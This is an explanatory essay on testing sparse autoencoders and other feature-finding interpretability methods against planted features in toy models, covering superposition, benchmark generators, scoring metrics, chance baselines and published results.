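# What recovering planted features in toy models proves about interpreting large language models

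## Features, superposition and the argument from planted features

At each layer, a large language model computes a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, for each token (a word or part of a word). The next layer takes these vectors as input. Interpretability researchers try to learn what information the vectors hold by looking for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this clause describes music". Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check whether the features a method finds are correct.

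Researchers therefore also test their methods on data where they know the answer. They make up a set of feature directions, add these together in random combinations to produce artificial activations, give the method only the activations, and check whether it returns the original directions. These made-up directions are called *planted features*. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool for finding features in language models, are trusted partly because of these tests. It is not obvious how much a pass or a fail on artificial data should count.

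### Activations as sums of directions

The tests rest on a picture of how networks store features. Each feature has a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength:

a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here n is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is its value on this input. The list of values x is called the *code*. With the directions as columns of a matrix W, the equation becomes a = Wx. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that real networks work this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a feature may still be a very complicated function of the text, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear.

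In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. The same was true for photographs of a dog and a cat.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that is using *superposition*. Some of its feature directions must overlap, so reading off one feature also picks up traces of others, called *interference*. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. Many features of language look sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that language models contain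 information about people with a modest public presence, whose names presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens.

Superposition would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. It would also defeat methods such as principal component analysis, which return at most d directions. *Sparse coding* has no such ceiling. It looks for a set of directions, possibly many more than d, such that every activation is a sum of just a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does this. In slightly simplified notation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

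f = σ(E(a − c) + b)

â = Df + c

The encoder subtracts an offset c from the activation, takes m weighted sums of the result (the rows of the matrix E hold the weights), adds a bias b to each sum, and applies a function σ. In the simplest version σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The m outputs f are the *latents*. The decoder then scales each column of D by its latent, adds the columns up and restores the offset, which gives a rebuilt activation â. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small:

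L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes latent activity with weight λ, so that most latents stay at zero on most inputs. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest latents. Either way, researchers hope that the columns of D turn out to be the feature directions and f the code, but the loss measures only reconstruction error and latent activity and has no term for whether this happens.

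### Three colours in a plane

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a system has to store amounts of red, green and blue (n = 3) in two numbers (d = 2). It gives the colours directions 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A dark red with code (1/3, 0, 0) is stored as the point (1/3, 0). A medium salmon with code (1, 2/3, 2/3) is stored as the same point, because its first coordinate is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and its green and blue contributions cancel in the second. Someone who sees only the two stored numbers can't tell the colours apart.

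The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t of every colour doesn't move the point. Each point in the plane therefore stands for a whole line of codes (r + t, g + t, b + t). If amounts are never negative and at most two colours are active (k = 2), the smallest of the three amounts must be zero. Exactly one code on each line meets that condition, so every code can be read back. The plane no longer determines the code when k = 3, because equal amounts of all three colours land on the origin, as black does.

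Both conditions are needed. If amounts could be negative, the code (0, −1/3, −1/3) would have only two active colours and would still collide with dark red. The sparsity condition is an assumption about the data that no one can confirm from the two stored numbers. Someone who applies the k = 2 rule to a salmon sample gets dark red, with no sign that the answer is wrong.

### Superposition in a trained toy model

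In the colour example someone chose the directions. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would produce overlapping directions without anyone putting them there. They generated artificial inputs x in which each entry is one feature. An entry is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes the n entries into d numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

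a = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀa + b)

Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When all features were always active, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

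The ReLU matters because of what it does to interference. For the linear version, the loss behaves like a sum of two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The letter I stands for importance. The first part shrinks when a feature gets a direction of full length, and the second grows whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. With these two parts alone, representing more than d features never lowers their sum. With a ReLU and a single active feature, a negative overlap produces a negative reading for the absent feature, which the ReLU turns into zero, removing the error. Opposite pairs of features avoid error in this way. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, but a negative bias b can suppress the small false readings that result.

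Two features stored in opposite directions cancel when both are active at once. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features, each active with probability p, are stored in one dimension. Keeping one feature and always guessing "off" for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², since errors occur only when both are on. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.05 with one feature stored and 0.005 with both. Superposition has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

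The result showed that superposition can arise in a trained network. It also gave researchers a network with superposition whose features they knew, because they had written the inputs themselves. Elhage and colleagues remark that superposition is hard to study in real models because the true features are unknown. One of the three ways they list to deal with superposition is to find the overlapping directions after training, which they describe as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". If so, it makes sense to first try a sparse coding method where the right directions are known, and researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, did that with a sparse autoencoder later in 2022. Others have since tested methods on toy models too. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a measure of how much superposition a network has and first tests it on 100 toy models. When computed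 from the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, as it would have to be for a real network, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken directly from the toy models' weights.

### Three targets of recovery

"The method recovers the features" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

*Code recovery* means finding which features are active on a given input, and how strongly. In the colour example, the directions were given and the question was whether two numbers were enough to determine three amounts. The answer depended on the geometry of the directions and on how many colours were active.

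In *direction recovery*, the researcher must find the directions themselves from a large collection of activation vectors, with no list of colours. If many samples contain a single colour, the points line up along three rays that reveal the directions, but if nearly every sample mixes colours, the points fill the plane and no rays stand out. Even in the best case, the data cannot determine the order of the directions or their scale.

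The remaining target is the set of *features the network uses*, those whose values affect what later layers compute. In a post asking whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own features, Stefan Heimersheim gives two hypothetical cases where a method might find real structure in the data but miss this target. In the first, a language model never saw Wikipedia in training, and someone fits a sparse autoencoder to its activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder will probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, but Heimersheim would not call that a feature of the model, which had no training data that would lead it to learn a direction for that syntax. In the second case, which matters more for safety, an autoencoder trained on a model's activations while it plays the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization finds a "strategic deception" direction.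 The model itself uses a broader feature, such as "power dynamics", and the deceptive moments in those games happen to cluster. A monitor built on the deception direction would then miss deception in other settings.

Even in a toy model, a sparse autoencoder can recover a feature's direction without recovering its code. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained an Elhage-type network with 8 dimensions on 32 features, of which it represented 22. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring sign, as is common. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In a deliberately poor one, 17 of the 22 never did, including some whose cosine was almost exactly 1.

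Opposite pairs account for part of this, even in the good autoencoder. If two features point in opposite directions, a latent aligned with one of them also counts as a perfect match for the other once the sign is ignored. But latents take only positive values, so this latent fires for its own feature and stays silent for the opposite one. Pushing activations along its direction with the right sign still changed the network's output for the silent feature, with high specificity. So a researcher could steer the feature through that latent and could not detect it there. A score based on cosines alone would have recorded a plain success. (Ignoring the sign is a choice of scoring, and a stricter match would have caught the opposite pairs.)

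Tests for the features a network uses are different because they have to perturb the network and observe the effect. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes one such test, which perturbs activations along pairs of directions and fits the response with a superellipse, a curve whose exponent p is 2 for an ordinary ellipse. A larger p suggests that the network handles those directions differently from arbitrary ones. To validate the method, the paper also applies it to a toy network with known features. In that network, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from them.

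### The argument

An early and explicit step from toy data to language models appears in a comment by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, printed with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. In their first results, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had learned directions almost identical to the planted ones. They found this encouraging because it indicated that a fairly simple method "should be able to recover the features used by neural networks", but only "inasmuch as they have them". Heimersheim states the common view that "SAEs are well-motivated because they do recover superposed features in toy models", then explains why he is not sure this carries over to language models.

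Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method recovers planted features from artificial activations.
2. The activations of language models resemble those artificial activations in the respects that matter for the method.
3. Therefore, what the method finds in a language model's activations are that model's features.

Experiments can settle premise 1 for a given generator (the recipe that produces the artificial data) and scoring method. Premise 2 is much harder to check because the relevant respects include how many features the model has, how often they occur together and how their directions overlap, and nobody has a list of those features. Shi and colleagues therefore hold that a synthetic test establishes recovery for the chosen generator, and that applying the result to a trained network requires a separate check. Elhage and colleagues list "How realistic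 are these toy models?" among their open questions.

Heimersheim has a more specific worry about premise 2. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues is trained only to compress sparse features and reconstruct them. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same task, so it is unsurprising that the two arrive at the same directions. A language model is trained for a different task, and the most compact sparse description of its activations may not be the one its later layers use.

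Some researchers try to support premise 2 with evidence or theory instead of assuming it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a large generator with correlated and hierarchical features and found that it reproduced several known quirks of sparse autoencoders on language models. For example, one type of autoencoder reconstructed activations very well but was bad at finding features in both settings. They conclude that results on their benchmark transfer to language models. The shared quirks make the resemblance more plausible, though the same quirk can have different causes. Klindt and colleagues start from theorems showing that a network trained on classification recovers the underlying variables of its data up to a linear map, then apply sparse coding. As Shi and colleagues note, the linear theorem assumes as many underlying variables as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

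The word "features" also changes meaning between premise 1 and the conclusion. Many generators only add vectors together and compute nothing with the result. The planted features are therefore not used for anything, so a method can get a perfect score without being tested on whether it finds what a network uses. A sceptic could accept both premises and still conclude only that the method finds the directions from which the activations are built.

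The toy test is still useful, but failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 200 methods and half would work on language models. Of those that would work, 95% pass the toy test, but so do 80% of those that would not, because the toy data are clean and simple.

| | Pass the toy test | Fail the toy test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 methods that work on language models | 95 | 5 |
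| 100 methods that do not | 80 | 20 |
| Share of the column that works | 95 of 175, or 54% | 5 of 25, or 20% |

A pass raises the chance that a method works only from 50% to 54%, while a fail lowers it to 20%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark on this ground and call it a lower-bound test. Their generator satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so they argue that a method that fails on it has "little hope on real LLMs".

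The asymmetry depends on the toy problem being easier than the real one. Suppose instead that the generator has some awkward property that language models lack, so that only 70% of the working methods pass, along with 50% of the others. Starting from even odds, a method that fails then still has a 38% chance of working, so the researcher may discard a good method. The value of a pass depends mostly on how many bad methods also pass. If 20% of them passed instead of 80%, and 95% of the working methods still passed, a pass would raise the chance that a method works from 50% to 83%.

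## How a planted-feature experiment is built and scored

Whether a method "recovers the features" of artificial data depends on how the experimenter generates the data and measures recovery. SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built with their generator, is a good example because it is unusually elaborate and all its settings are public. It has n = 16,384 planted features in d = 768 dimensions.

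### From random directions to activations

The generator first creates a direction for each feature by drawing 768 random numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling them to a vector of length one. It then nudges all the directions apart for 100 steps, reducing the squared cosines between them. They can't all become perpendicular, since there are 21 times as many features as dimensions. After the last step, the absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15.

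The generator next selects which features are active on each sample. Features' firing rates follow a Zipf-like law, as word frequencies do. A few features fire on up to 40% of samples, while the rarest fire on 0.05%. An average of k = 34 features are active per sample, so the average feature fires on about 0.2% of samples.

If features were independent, the generator could toss a biased coin for each one. To make some of them fire together, it gives every feature i a normally distributed score gᵢ and turns the feature on when the score passes a threshold. For a feature with a 5% firing rate the threshold is 1.64, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Each score is a weighted sum of 25 random numbers that all features share, plus some noise of its own:

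gᵢ = Fᵢ,₁ε₁ + … + Fᵢ,₂₅ε₂₅ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

Features with similar weights F tend to pass their thresholds on the same samples. The weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between two scores is typically about 0.05 in size (0.1² × √25). Even a correlation this small matters for rare events. Two features that each fire on 0.2% of samples, and whose scores correlate at 0.05, are active together about 1.6 times as often as independent features.

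Every active feature then gets a strength drawn from a normal distribution, with negative values cut off at zero. The mean strength ranges from 5.0 for the most frequent features to 4.0 for the rarest.

Finally, the generator arranges some features in a hierarchy. A golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a "golden retriever" feature should not be active without "dog" and "animal". The hierarchy contains 10,880 features in 128 trees with four levels, where every feature above the bottom level has four children: 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880. The generator switches off any child whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are active, it keeps one at random, because an animal is not both a dog and a bird. It also makes a child activate more strongly when its parent does. The remaining 5,504 features are not in any tree.

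These rules delete many firings, so the generator raises the firing rates in advance to compensate. Suppose "animal" should fire on 20% of samples and "dog" on 5%. If the generator drew them independently at those rates and then deleted every "dog" firing without "animal", "dog" would remain on only 1% of samples. It therefore draws "dog" at 25% (0.05/0.20), plus a little more to make up for firings deleted in favor of a sibling. The correction is only approximate. Trees also correlate features far more strongly than the shared random numbers do. A child whose parent fires on 2% of samples is active together with that parent 50 times as often as if the two were independent.

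Finally, the generator multiplies each active direction by its strength, then sums the results and a constant offset. These vectors have an average length of 28, about the length of a sum of 34 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 4.8 (√34 × 4.8 ≈ 28). An autoencoder trains on 200 million of them.

The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect autoencoders for language models to have fewer latents than the models have features. According to their documentation, about 25 of the 34 active features come from the 4,096 most frequent ones. Even an ideal autoencoder of this width would have no latents for the other nine.

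### Which settings are guesses

Some settings are based on a real model. The average length of 28, for instance, matches activations in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit they do not know how to set the number of features, the strength of the correlations, the amount of hierarchy or the level of superposition. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model.

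The number of features may be the least worrying of these guesses, at least for overlap. Going from 16,000 features to a million in the same space brings the nearest neighbours only slightly closer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with a larger activation space, would overlap about as much as their 16,000 do in 768 dimensions. This assumes the directions are random. In a real model, "dog" and "cat" may well point in similar directions, whereas in SynthSAEBench-16k a child feature's direction is unrelated to its parent's.

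Other experimenters made different assumptions. The 2022 generator from Conjecture already had correlated features with unequal firing rates, but it had only twice as many features as dimensions and no hierarchy. Shi and colleagues describe a design by Korznikov and colleagues that plants 3,200 independently drawn directions in 100 dimensions and gives the autoencoder 3,200 latents. This design removes correlation, hierarchy and any mismatch between the number of features and the number of latents.

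*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) aims for more realistic directions by taking them from the decoder of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-3-270M, keeping only those whose cosines with one another are below 0.2. This is sensible but somewhat circular, because the directions are realistic only to the extent that the autoencoder got them right. The 0.2 limit also excludes the closest neighbours, which are probably the hardest to tell apart.

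### Scoring the directions

Let wᵢ be the direction of planted feature i and vⱼ the decoder direction of latent j, both with length one. The simplest score, which Conjecture used, is the *mean maximum cosine similarity*. For every planted feature, find the latent with the highest cosine, then average over features:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ (wᵢ · vⱼ)

The maximum is necessary because the latents come in no particular order. But one latent can be the best match for several features, and latents that match nothing don't lower the score.

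*One-to-one matching* prevents this double use. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, pairs latents with features to maximize the sum of the cosines, and no latent or feature appears in more than one pair. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the average cosine of the pairs, ignoring sign. SynthSAEBench-16k has 12,288 more features than the autoencoder has latents, and these unpaired features don't count toward the score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an oracle whose decoder consists of the first 4,096 planted directions. It scores a perfect 1.0 even though it lacks three quarters of the features.

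Both scores are averages, so an autoencoder that finds half of the features can score the same as one that finds none. Suppose one autoencoder finds half of the features exactly and matches each of the others only by accident, with a cosine of 0.14. Its mean is 0.57. Another autoencoder with a cosine of 0.57 for every feature has the same mean, but it has found none of them, because each match is off by 55 degrees. Such in-between cosines arise easily. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and two latents point along w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, one-to-one matching gives both latents a cosine of 0.71, even though each mixes the two features equally.

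The *share of features above a cosine threshold* separates these cases, at 50% for the first autoencoder and zero for the second. The threshold is arbitrary, though. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8 and Bal uses 0.9, so their percentages are not comparable. A latent that just passes 0.8 still has 36% of its squared length outside the feature's direction (1 − 0.8²), while one at 0.79 gets no credit.

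A fourth score, *uniqueness*, is the number of different planted features that are closest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. A low value means that many latents share the same closest features. A high value means very little by itself, because a latent may be far from even its closest feature.

### What chance alone achieves

These scores mean little unless we know what a dictionary of random directions would score. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is close to normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The largest of 3,200 normal draws lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, which would give a cosine of 0.36. The exact distribution has slightly thinner tails, so on average the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given feature. Ignoring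 the sign gives each direction two chances to match and raises this to 0.36.

In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.036, and the best match among 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.13, or 0.14 if the sign is ignored. A mean maximum cosine of 0.4 would therefore be barely above chance on the data with 3,200 features but far above chance in SynthSAEBench-16k. Wider dictionaries also produce more matches by chance, so part of any gain from adding latents is an artefact.

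The chance level for uniqueness is high. If 4,096 latents each pick one of 16,384 features at random, few pick the same one, so the expected score is about 0.88.

Cosine thresholds of 0.8 or 0.9 reliably exclude chance matches in 100 or more dimensions, where a random direction practically never gets that close to a feature, but not in very small models. Bal's toy network has 8 dimensions and the autoencoders have 128 latents. The best of 128 random directions in 8 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.83 with a given feature, ignoring sign, and for 11% of features that cosine exceeds 0.90.

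### Scoring the firing and the reconstruction

To score the code, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to its decoder direction. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active. *Recall* is the share of the feature's active samples on which the latent fires. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so features that no latent matches don't count here either.

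What counts as a good F1 depends on how common the feature is. A useless latent that fires on every sample has an F1 of 0.57 for a feature that is active 40% of the time (precision 0.4, recall 1), but only 0.001 for one that is active 0.05% of the time. An average F1 can also hide failure on rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find. To address this and the problem of shared latents, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses one-to-one matching, counts only positive cosines, and reports a separate F1 for the rarest quarter of the features.

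F1 also doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. Bal tested how much this can matter by fixing which latents were active on each sample and re-optimising only their strengths. In an autoencoder with a penalty on latent activity, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average, because the penalty had pushed them all down. In an autoencoder that keeps only the largest latents, the average didn't change.

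*Explained variance* measures the reconstruction:

1 − (mean of ‖a − â‖²) / (total variance of a)

Explained variance doesn't use the planted features, so researchers can compute it on a language model too, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of recovery. If there is no limit on the number of active latents, 768 perpendicular directions and their opposites can perfectly reconstruct every activation in a 768-dimensional space, whatever the true features are. Researchers therefore have to consider it together with L0, the average number of active latents. Even at a fixed L0, explained variance depends mostly on common features. A feature that fires on 40% of samples with strength 5 contributes a variance of about 6 (0.4 × 25 − 2²), while one that fires on 0.05% with strength 4 contributes 0.008. Missing 750 such rare features could therefore lower an autoencoder's explained variance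 only as much as missing one common feature.

### Right direction, wrong firing

Direction scores look only at the decoder, while the encoder determines when a latent fires. The two have separate weights and can succeed or fail separately. Take 1,000 samples, of which 200 contain "animal" and 50 of those also contain "dog". The two features have perpendicular directions and equal strength. Here are three possible latents, scored as detectors of "dog":

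| Decoder direction | Fires on | Cosine with "dog" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly "dog" | all 50 dogs and 150 other samples | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| exactly "dog" | 10 of the 50 dogs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| halfway between "dog" and "animal" | exactly the 50 dogs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two latents with a perfect direction are poor detectors, one because its threshold is too low and the other because its threshold is too high. The latent with the mixed direction detects dogs perfectly, and hierarchical data favor such a latent because "animal" is present whenever "dog" is. Its direction is equally close to both features, however, so its official score depends on luck. If the benchmark assigns it to "animal", recall drops to 50 out of 200 and F1 to 0.40.

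As a control, Chanin made an extreme version by shuffling a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents. The set of directions is unchanged, so one-to-one matching gives the same score, but the latents now fire for features unrelated to their directions. The scores also diverge in ordinary autoencoders as L0 rises: the direction score stays high, while F1 peaks and then declines for most types of autoencoder. Tuning L0 on one score may therefore lead to a different autoencoder than tuning it on the other.

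### A causal test of matched latents

Bal also tested whether changing a matched latent changes the right output. Bal compared a good autoencoder, which keeps the 4 largest latents on each sample, with a deliberately weak one that keeps 13. On an average sample, fewer than two of the toy network's features are active. In 8 dimensions, 13 latents can rebuild almost any vector, so the limit of 13 does little to make the weak autoencoder learn the planted directions.

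For each of the 22 features that the network represents, Bal took the latent whose direction was closest to the feature's, ignoring sign, and ran two interventions. For *ablation*, Bal used inputs that contained only this feature, set the latent to zero, and passed the rebuilt activation through the toy network's output layer. The score is the drop in the feature's own output divided by the average change in the other outputs. For *steering*, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent and measured the rise in the feature's output.

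In the good autoencoder, the median ablation ratio was 169, meaning the intended output moved 169 times as much as the others. In the weak one, the median was zero because the 17 silent latents left nothing to ablate.

The 17 out of 22 features are counted from closest matches of any quality. Bal's abstract presents them as features that passed the 0.90 cosine threshold, and Shi and colleagues repeat this, but Bal names only one that passed, with a cosine of 0.92. Over three training runs, autoencoders with the weak setting recovered on average 11% of the 22 features at that threshold, or two to three features. 128 random directions would reach the same share. Most of the 17 features had therefore never been recovered, so it is unsurprising that latents pointing in other directions stay inactive.

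Bal got better evidence by retraining both autoencoders with settings that make the computation exactly repeatable and looking only at features above the threshold. The good autoencoder recovered all 22, again with 2 silent latents. The weak one recovered 18, of which 3 had silent latents, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9995. All five recovered features with silent latents came from the opposite pairs described earlier. Bal's only explanation for the weak autoencoder's large jump, from 11% to 18 of 22, is that training under the new settings arrived at different weights.

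Among the matched latents that fired, cosine correlated with the specificity of the ablation effect at 0.86 in the good autoencoder but only 0.47 in the weak one. If this holds more widely, cosines are less informative about weak autoencoders, which most need checking. The evidence is thin, because the rerun had only one training run per autoencoder and about 20 features in each. Bal also presented every feature alone, so the ablations can't show what happens when several features interfere.

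Bal also tried the test on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cryptography. The reference direction for each concept was an estimate, the difference between average activations on prompts with and without the concept. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. A low cosine could mean that the autoencoder missed the concept or that the estimate was poor.

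## What planted-feature experiments have found

Planted-feature experiments range from near-complete recovery to almost none, and three studies cover that range. Their designs differ so much that neither the successes nor the failures transfer easily to a language model.

### Near-complete recovery in 2022

Conjecture's toy data had 512 features in 256 dimensions. The autoencoder was the simplest kind, with ReLU latents and an *L1 penalty*, the term λ(f₁ + … + fₘ) in the loss. In the main experiment, the autoencoder had 512 latents, one for each feature. It recovered nearly all the planted directions when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a smaller λ, it could still rebuild the activations well, but its directions were wrong. With a much larger λ, too few latents were active.

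This mildly surprised the researchers, who had thought that training might well find directions that gave a low loss but had little to do with the planted ones. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered almost all the planted features, although they needed a larger λ. This was partly because, as Lee Sharkey later noted, the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, so doubling their number halved the penalty on each one.

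Nobody can measure recovery on a language model, so Conjecture looked for other signs that λ and the width are right, and tested them first on the toy data. One sign is *dead latents*, which never fire. They almost never appeared until the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Another sign is a flat stretch in the loss. The reconstruction error barely changed over the range of λ where recovery was good, then jumped beyond it. The team also compared dictionaries of different widths, reasoning that agreement between two dictionaries suggests both are right, because they could be wrong in many different ways. Agreement peaked where the smaller dictionary had the right width.

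The team then made the same plots for a six-layer language model it had trained on Wikipedia text, and these plots did not look like the toy ones. In the layer the team chose as typical, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents. The team could not clearly determine the width from the loss, and dictionaries of different widths often had quite different directions.

Conjecture listed possible reasons, two of which concern the runs themselves. The dictionaries may have been too small, or training may have stopped before the directions settled. The other reasons concern the toy data. A real feature may spread over a range of directions rather than having just one. Real activations may contain noise that no feature explains. The activations came from a part of the network where values are mostly positive, whereas the planted directions had entries of both signs. Two features per dimension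 may be far too few, and the correlations and differences in firing rate may have been unrealistic. Sharkey later wrote of strongly suspecting that the language model runs were undertrained. Sharkey also regretted publishing a tentative estimate that the small model had over 100,000 features, because many readers took it too seriously. That estimate was based partly on the missing dead latents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) got better results from a much larger version of the last check in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries of width 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. This fits Sharkey's suspicion, although the models also differed. But agreement is weaker evidence than Conjecture assumed, because autoencoders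 trained with the same loss can make the same mistake, such as merging "dog" with "animal" at every width.

### Almost no recovery in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that two features per dimension make the problem too easy, since autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. In their design of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, features fire independently, 20 per sample on average. They gave every autoencoder as many latents as features and a target L0 of 20, so both settings were right from the start, which nobody can arrange on a language model. They tested four types:

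- *TopK* keeps the 20 largest latents on every sample.
- *BatchTopK* keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of samples, so one sample may have more than 20 and another fewer.
- *JumpReLU* gives every latent its own learned threshold and sets the latent to zero below it.
- *Matryoshka* autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each of them to rebuild the activations alone.

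When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, where a feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these three types explained about 67% of the variance.

In this design, an explained variance of 67% is no evidence of recovery, because random directions could explain about as much. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given activation have cosines of about 0.28 with it. By a rough calculation, the best weighted sum of those 20 reproduces about two thirds of the activation's squared length.

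Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which features fired at different rates, from about one sample in 16 for the most frequent to one in 316,000 for the rarest. All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them frequent ones.

This failure looks larger when measured by the share of features missed than by the share of firings missed. Under this distribution of rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. If TopK recovered roughly the most frequent features, the ones it missed account for about 1% of firings. That loss is small if the goal is to summarize typical activations, but not if the goal is to find rare features.

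Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did so much better because a hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The hard limit does not fit the data better. The number of active features varies from sample to sample, usually between about 16 and 24, and is exactly 20 on only 9% of samples. TopK found the directions even though only BatchTopK can follow that variation.

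TopK had a similar advantage in Bal's small toy network. At an L0 of about 4, it recovered all 22 represented features, while an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered 77% of them on average. But TopK's recovery fell to 53% at k = 6 and 23% at k = 9. Reconstruction kept improving as k grew, and at k = 13, where recovery was worst, the error was 34 times lower than at k = 4. Success with k set correctly is therefore weak evidence that TopK will succeed on a language model, where researchers have to guess k and can't use the reconstruction error to correct the guess.

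Korznikov and colleagues have another reason to doubt that TopK's success carries over. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK autoencoders with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures. The researchers conclude that the good recovery was an artefact of the simple toy setting. This doesn't follow, because their main argument is that those measures can't distinguish recovered features from random directions. If so, the measures also can't show that TopK failed to recover features in Gemma.

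### Mixed results on SynthSAEBench-16k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on their benchmark: L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and one based on matching pursuit, described below. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five autoencoders at each setting. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best directions and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly.

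To see how much better a detector could be, they also trained *probes*, which are linear classifiers that learn from labelled examples. They trained one probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the true firings as labels, and the average F1 was 0.974. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect these features, and a weighted sum with a threshold is enough to extract it. The autoencoders, which were trained without labels, detected the features less accurately.

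The scoring may explain part of the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximize F1 for its feature, but counted a latent as firing whenever it was above zero. A latent that fires weakly on many wrong samples therefore loses precision, even if a higher threshold would remove most of the errors.

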